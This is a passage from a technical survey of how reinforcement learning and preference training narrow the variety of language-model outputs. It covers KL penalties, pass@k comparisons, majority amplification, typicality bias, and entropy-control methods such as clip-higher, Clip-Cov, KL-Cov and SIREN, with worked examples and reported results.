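"Collapsed" here means training broke down, which is different from mode collapse. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with several values of β. With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every value but one. Models trained with K1 in the reward scored better on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. The final tests measured average accuracy over 32 attempts, so they do not show which version kept the most variety.

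GRPO puts K3 in the loss. Multiplying by s replaces the policy's probabilities with the reference model's, so on average the penalty moves the policy towards the reference model's distribution at each token exactly as a forward KL would. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have used the forward KL by accident. This complicates the case against the reverse KL, since standard GRPO does not follow the reverse KL's gradient. But GRPO applies the penalty only to texts that the current policy writes. The penalty can restore a neglected word in the middle of a familiar solution, but it does not train the policy to continue a solution whose opening the policy no longer uses.

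Large training systems often generate answers and update weights at the same time, so the answers come from an older copy of the policy. None of the four versions gives the correct gradient in that case, but Shah and colleagues still found that a penalty could make such training more stable.

### The penalty covers only the training prompts

Every version above averages the penalty over the prompts in the training data. In RL on mathematics, the penalty therefore measures how far the model's answers to mathematics questions have moved from the reference model's. The model could have a KL of zero on all those questions and still have forgotten how to write a poem or refuse a dangerous request.

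The penalty may protect other abilities indirectly, because they depend on the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlates with KL on the new task, which supports this, though they say nobody yet knows why the two are linked. Direct tests are less encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty from GRPO usually made little difference to forgetting, and OpenAI needed replay even though its early chat training included a KL penalty in the reward.

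To protect those abilities, an engineer can also compute the penalty on other text, as in replay with the KL loss or content-free anchoring. Neither method does anything specific to preserve the variety of answers to the training prompts.

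## How much variety is lost in reasoning models and in chat models

A reasoning model that has lost a solution method may fail every problem that needs it, and a chat model may give only one opinion on a question where people hold several. The loss is easier to measure in reasoning models because a program can check hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

### One attempt and many

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.5 per attempt and the second with probability 0.05. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.95 and never solves the second.

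| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

RL has nearly doubled the accuracy of a single attempt, but when each model gets three attempts at a problem, the base model is more likely to get at least one right. The RL model is therefore better for someone who takes the first answer, while the base model is better for someone who can check many attempts, for example by running code.

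Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers usually run a larger number, n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of ten attempts are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model could keep a perfect score after losing all but one method for each.

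### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL on problems with checkable answers. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on mathematics with pictures. The RL models solved more problems when the models had only a few attempts at each one, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest Qwen base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts.

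The RL models solved almost no problems that their base models could not. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another RL model failed four that its base model solved and solved one that its base model did not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The results are in per cent.

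| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so stopping at step 150 would have avoided most of the loss. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the later steps probably fitted the model to those problems.

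Some of the paper's own results don't support its claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three algorithms slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier test, all six scored higher than the base model. Yue and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This fits the earlier finding that such a weak penalty preserves little, but that finding doesn't explain why coverage got worse.

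A small replication in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would amount to one problem, though the paper presents the result as decisive.

### Longer training

Nvidia researchers replied with ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that the crossing appears in subjects that base models were already trained on heavily, and that long RL runs can extend a model's abilities in others. ProRL starts from a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. It uses GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model, so that the penalty does not keep the policy close to its starting point for the whole run.

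*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which ProRL's lead author co-wrote, compared ProRL with its starting model question by question. For most questions, the models had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model missed, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it missed 175 that the starting model solved.

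Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may solve a very hard question in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But sampling the same model twice would have produced about equal gains and losses. A count of 175 against 48 is far too uneven to be chance, while the 23 losses and 16 gains for a 14-billion-weight Phi-4 model could be. The overall loss was small. In the six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, RL models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that their starting models could solve.

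ProRL's gains in reliability were much larger. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% for the starting model to 96% for ProRL, although both models solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, accuracy on one attempt rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the puzzles and ProRL only 30%.

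Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and separately with SFT. With a single attempt at each Minerva question, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. SFT's example solutions can introduce methods that the base model rarely uses. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

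### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

The choice of problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, then trained on one group at a time. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's, while easier groups could lower it, and the drop tended to be larger the easier the problems were.

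The same paper reports that RL solved some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so a second set of attempts by the unchanged base model would also solve some of these problems. A fair test also has to count the problems that the base model solved and the RL model did not.

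Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give figures for both in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method addresses GRPO's inability to learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. In each of three rounds, they measure how many attempts the model needs to solve each training problem. They pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256. They then use SFT to train the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, and continue GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

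Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve, and failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Resampling alone would be unlikely to produce this net gain of 188 problems.

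Much of the improvement may come from the teacher's solutions, which could have supplied methods that RL then made reliable. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got only 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt, whereas *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured 80.9% for an older DeepSeek model with less than a fifth as many weights. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain the gap. If so, some of the 226 problems became solvable because the models learned to keep to the length limit or the required format.

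### Evolution strategies

Ba and colleagues tested whether a different training algorithm, an evolution strategy, avoids the loss of variety. The algorithm makes many copies of a model (32 in their main experiments), adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores each copy's answers. It then moves the original weights towards the noise of the copies that scored above average and away from the noise of the others. It aims to maximise the same expected reward as GRPO.

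They trained three chat models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested each on six tasks. The model trained with GRPO scored lower than the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The averages for Llama 3.2 3B were as follows, in per cent.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
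| Evolution strategy | 45.9 | 75.8 | 80.4 |

This supports the earlier theoretical point that maximising expected reward does not by itself force a collapse. But five of the six tasks were unlike the training data, so forgetting may explain part of GRPO's fall. The models also learned less from the evolution strategy. It left Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged, with pass@1 half a point lower and pass@32 a tenth of a point higher.

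When the team trained a small DeepSeek model on harder mathematics, GRPO raised average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 47.7% to 52.9% and pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%. The evolution strategy reached 49.9% pass@1 and 78.9% pass@32. Narrowing at these values of k therefore depends on the training problems as well as the algorithm.

### Ability or lucky guesses

At large k, a model can score well on a multiple-choice test by guessing. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, one of Ba and colleagues' untrained models scored 21.4% with one attempt per question and 94.4% with 32. Random guessing would score 25% and 99.99%. A model's pass@32 on such a test can therefore fall simply because the model has stopped guessing.

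Guessing can matter even when a test is not multiple choice. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser with 1,024 attempts would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Models don't guess uniformly, but they can reach a plausible number by bad reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions. On the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model reached at least one right answer through sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model did so in five of six clear cases and the RL model in four of six. The models' curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the crossings at a few hundred attempts, though these hand checks covered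 few problems. Results at several thousand attempts are less reliable on tests that check only the final answer.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains but cannot add to it. But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what the base model produces in a certain number of attempts.

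Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts on average. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model will succeed in 11% of attempts. The base model could already produce every step, but sampling the whole solution from it would have been impractical. Most of the experiments above used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems those models could often solve before RL, so they show what common training recipes did but don't establish a general limit on what RL can do.

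### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard Bradley–Terry formula says that if two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, raters prefer the first with probability

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r₁ − r₂) ) )

If 60% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. RL with a KL penalty divides this difference by β. If β = 0.1 and the base model gives the two answers equal probabilities, the best policy is exp(4.055), or about 58, times as likely to give the first answer as the second, so it gives the first answer 98% of the time.

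Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. The best policy gives each a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to the power of 10 to 100. The same formula holds for direct preference optimisation. With an even base model, it gives the majority answer the following share of the output.

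| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model would also settle on one of two synonyms when people have no strong preference between them. The table supports this only for a weak penalty, since a 51% preference produces just a mild imbalance at β = 0.1.

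The base model's initial probabilities are a second source of imbalance. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly does not remove this imbalance. At β = 1, the policy matches the raters' preferences only if the base model gives each answer equal probability. For example, if 60% of raters prefer an answer that the base model gives 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 14% of the time. A smaller β would raise that share, but it would soon go far above 60%.

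Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority preference almost disappears. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the models often assigned nearly all of the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, because longer texts have much lower probabilities.

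Both groups propose changing the penalty. A KL penalty rewards both entropy and answers that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues weight these separately, with α for entropy and β for likelihood, which makes the best policy proportional to π_ref^(β/α) p^(1/α). With α at 0.2, the 60% majority gets 88% of the output instead of 98%. They found that an α between the usual setting and the one that gives full proportionality worked best, since answers became worse when α was very high.

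Xiao and colleagues first dropped the reference model, which in theory makes the policy's preferences match the raters' exactly. But OPT-1.3B then wrote gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the entropy term rewards them too. Their working version applies the entropy term only to answers with a reasonably high probability under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

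### The taste for familiar text

Majority amplification needs at least a small majority. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters supply one even between equally good answers, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α now measures the strength of the bias. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, since the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is then proportional to

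π_ref(y)^γ exp( r_true(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The bias raises the base model's ratio between two equally good answers to the power γ. If that ratio is 3 to 2 and α equals β, it becomes 9 to 4. If α is five times β, the ratio becomes about 11 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

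The test shows that raters favour likely text, but this may be because likely text is clearer, which matching the answers for correctness does not rule out. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 estimated from the average corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. That makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1, if helpfulness ratings and rewards share a scale. The effect could still be large for long answers. If two of them differ by 50 nats in total log-probability, the bias multiplies the odds of the more familiar one over the other by 17.

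Typicality bias cannot explain why reasoning models trained with automatic checkers lose variety, because that training uses no human ratings. The bias is better seen as one more cause alongside those described earlier, although Zhang and colleagues call it a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the remedy in the same paper, needs no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A model that favors typical replies answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but it answers a request for a range of jokes with a varied list, because that is the typical reply to such a request.

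The team compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. They collected 30 answers to each prompt from a range of commercial and open models. The diversity score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 100 if they have nothing in common. Human raters also judged the similarity of pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

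| Task | Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting. More than half of the gain in diversity scores came from asking for a list, and for jokes the share was nearly 90%. A model that writes five jokes in a row can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, so asking it for probabilities as well may contribute little. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse when asked for several answers.

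*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities when models were told to give every answer they could think of to simple open questions. At 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% when the same request also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, coverage was 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, coverage was 77.6% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for the Llama model.

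The extra variety can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. Qwen's average score on three tests was 27.2% before training. It was 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, 30.5% on problems requested in plain lists, and 32.7% on problems requested in lists with probabilities. They also estimate that their method recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so the chat model must have kept much of the variety it no longer showed in ordinary use.

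### When narrowing helps and when it harms

Less variety in a model's answers helps when a question has one right answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats. Its token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 over the same training, so a model's answers can become less varied even as its wording becomes more varied.

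Some models' outputs are also too varied to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs could be either more or less varied than the human data they were supposed to match, and that SFT could correct either mismatch.

Whether a model should amplify the majority's preference depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. If each rater has a 60% chance of recognising the better answer, a 60% majority in a large group is good evidence that the preferred answer is better, and the model should give it nearly every time. If the split instead reflects different values, a model that gives the majority's view 98% of the time misrepresents the public.

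Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the base model gave all four equal probability and the KL penalty weight β were 0.1, the optimal trained model would name the most popular policy more than 99.99% of the time. Real models come close to this. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and others in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

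In creative work, a model that loses variety repeats itself. For *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person. In 10,000 attempts, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Direct preference optimisation reduced variety further, especially when the training pairs came from the model being trained, which again created a feedback loop.

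Their remedy builds each training pair from the rarest of the good enough answers, as the better example, and the most common of the poor ones, as the worse example. When trained this way on its own current answers, the model produced up to 45.6% more variety in the invented people's attributes than with ordinary direct preference optimisation, without a loss of quality.

Losing variety also makes search less effective, even if the loss began as a matter of taste. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 60% of the preferred geometry solutions use classical arguments and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, the best policy would use coordinates less than 2% of the time. On a problem that only coordinates can solve, the chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts would be 16%, compared with 99% if the model had kept the original proportions.

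## Why entropy falls in reinforcement learning, and how entropy bonuses counter it

Nobody can list every solution a reasoning model might write, so engineers usually monitor the model's token-level entropy to detect narrowing. The training program calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position in the sampled answers, then averages over all positions in the batch. If a model gives two tokens equal probability at every tenth position and puts all its probability on one token everywhere else, its token-level entropy is about 0.07 nats.

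In RL without a KL penalty or an entropy term, the model's entropy tends to fall fast, a problem researchers call entropy collapse. When entropy is close to zero, the model writes nearly the same answer on every attempt, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

### When a reward lowers entropy and when it raises it

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one step of policy-gradient training changes the entropy at a given point in an answer:

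change in H ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a) A(a) )

Here a is a possible next token, A is its advantage and η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive when the update tends to favor more likely tokens. Rewarding an already likely token therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. The formula assumes small steps. It also assumes that each token's score in each context can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a neural network.

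Suppose a model begins 80% of its answers to a question with "Let" and 20% with "Consider", which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. One opening always leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one.

| | "Let" is right | "Consider" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of "Let" | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advantage of "Consider" | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Covariance | +0.071 | −0.071 |
| Entropy after a step with η = 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

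If "Consider" is the right choice, entropy rises only until the model uses it half the time. After that, "Consider" is the more likely token, so rewarding it lowers entropy.

A pretrained model's more likely tokens are usually the better ones, so the covariance is usually positive. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower level and stayed positive. It was also higher on questions that were easy for the model.

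### How early the entropy goes

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics and programming. In every case, accuracy on the test problems, R, followed the same kind of curve as entropy fell:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. For example, if a is 10 and b is 55, accuracy is 38.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 45% at zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so 45% is the most the model can reach.

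The runs lasted 2,400 steps. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for accuracy, but the fit alone does not establish this. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off together can often be fitted by a smooth curve with two free coefficients. Cui and colleagues also say that the law may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

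*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, for a simplified policy, the slope of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy. When the entropy is close to zero, the slope is too, so the policy barely learns even if its answers are wrong.

Late in training, a model can also lose variety without becoming much more accurate, as in Yue and colleagues' runs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model answered 64% of the training questions correctly in at least seven of eight attempts.

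### Adding entropy to the objective

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which the training program subtracts from the loss:

L(total) = L(RL) − λH

H is the token-level entropy and λ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus works well in games and robotics, where an agent has relatively few actions to choose from. A language model chooses from 100,000 tokens or more, almost all of which would be nonsense at any given point.

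Suppose only two tokens make sense. A model that puts all its probability on one has an entropy of zero, and one that splits its probability evenly between the two has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the second model moves 10% of its probability to 100,000 nonsensical tokens, spread evenly, its entropy rises to 2.10 nats. The entropy bonus therefore rewards adding the nonsense about twice as much as adding the sensible alternative. With a 10% chance of nonsense at each token, only about one answer in 200 would reach 50 tokens without any.

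In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that entropy exploded by step 40 when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus coefficient (λ) of 0.005. The model's first token on a competition problem was then almost uniformly random, and the rest of the answer was meaningless. Entropy did not explode with a λ of 0.001. They suggest that one odd token makes the model less certain about the next, so uncertainty builds up over a long answer.

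In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a λ of 0.001 or less hardly affected entropy and 0.01 made it explode. A λ of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy. The same λ stabilised one team's run and wrecked another's, so an engineer cannot safely copy the value from a paper.

Shen's analysis explains why the bonus suits some tasks better than others. Part of the limit on how much reward it can cost is

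λT log( V / N^(1/T) )

where T is the maximum length of an answer, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and N is the number of best answers. The possible cost grows with the vocabulary and shrinks when there are more good answers to find. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only one or five were.

Shen therefore calculates entropy over only the model's more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The program raises λ when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers λ when it rises above that range. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that switching a bonus on and off to keep entropy near a target slowed the collapse, but the target was another sensitive setting to tune.

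Jiang and colleagues' version, SIREN, also leaves out unlikely tokens. It applies only at the points where the model is least certain, which are often words such as "Then" that set the direction of an argument. It penalises the squared difference between the current entropy at those points and its value at the start of training, rather than rewarding ever more entropy.

It is still unclear whether RL on language models needs an entropy bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that teams have obtained strong results both with and without one.

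### Letting rare tokens rise faster

The clipping in GRPO restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining from a batch of samples when it reaches 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the two directions separate limits:

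clip( ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high )

The technique, called clip-higher, raises ε_high to 0.28. It leaves ε_low at 0.2 because a looser lower limit would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero. The rare token's probability can now reach 0.0128 in one batch. This small change compounds, so if the token rises as far as the limit allows for ten batches, its probability reaches 0.12 with clip-higher and 0.06 without.

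Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when ρ is 1, so clip-higher matters only if the program makes several updates from the same samples. The DAPO team made 16 updates from each batch. In their run with Qwen2.5-32B, clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. The complete system raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the largest single gain, eight points, came from replacing questions on which every answer earned the same reward.

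### Restraining a tiny share of tokens

Cui and colleagues act on the covariance itself. For each sampled token, they calculate

c = ( log π − mean log π ) × ( A − mean A )

where the means cover all the tokens in the batch. At the start of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average of c was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Restraining so few tokens should leave most of the learning intact.

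Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method randomly picks 0.02% of the tokens, all with c between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. Their KL-Cov method takes the tokens with the highest c (0.2% for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-weight one) and penalizes them, using a KL term, for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. They also tried the ordinary KL penalty, which steadied entropy but reduced accuracy.

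The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the plain average over seven mathematics tests, which differs slightly from the published averages.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
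| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |

On AIME 2024, clip-higher improved the larger model nearly as much as KL-Cov did, but KL-Cov's advantage is clearer on the other tests. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's after GRPO's had levelled off, whereas clip-higher raised entropy early and then became unstable. The test scores all measure accuracy per attempt, so they do not show whether the models found more ways to solve a problem.

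The methods may work mainly by keeping training from eliminating an unusual step because one attempt that used it failed. Cui and colleagues instead describe them as restraining tokens that are both likely and well rewarded, but the most extreme values of c probably belong to rare tokens in wrong answers. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if the batch average is −0.5, a token the model is certain of is only 0.5 above it, while a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is 6.4 below. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, that rare token has a c of 6.4.

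*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that the underlying estimate treats different contexts as equivalent and that the sharp cut-off may over-penalise tokens useful for exploration.

### Stronger updates where the model is uncertain

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, leave the objective alone and adjust each token's advantage:

A(shaped) = A + min( αH, |A| / κ )

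H is the entropy at that token. The program treats it as a fixed number, so the formula doesn't directly push entropy up. It rewards uncertain tokens more in right answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones. With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. In a right answer with an advantage of 1, a token with an entropy of 1 nat gets an advantage of 1.4, while one with an entropy of 0.05 nats gets 1.02. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, a token with an entropy of 1 nat gets −0.6.

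Reinforcing an uncertain choice makes the model more certain of it. After 2,000 steps with clip-higher, entropy was 0.17 nats with the method and 0.34 without it. Yet coverage mostly improved. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | GRPO with shaped advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@256 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
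| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023, pass@128 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MATH500, pass@16 | 88.8 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 74.0 |

The ten-point gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 amounts to only three problems. The gain on MATH500 is 43 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the method also made answers longer, so some of the extra coverage may come from trying more cases within one answer rather than from greater variety between answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 rose on AIME 2025 and fell by one problem on AIME 2024.

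Jiang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the same conditions. Their baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, first for a single attempt and then for the most common answer among 8 or 32 attempts.

| Method | Single attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
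| Dr. GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |

Only SIREN clearly beat the baseline, and its inventors ran the comparison. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did poorly. This does not contradict their success on the 32-billion-weight model, but it suggests that an engineer with a smaller model should not count on a gain from them.

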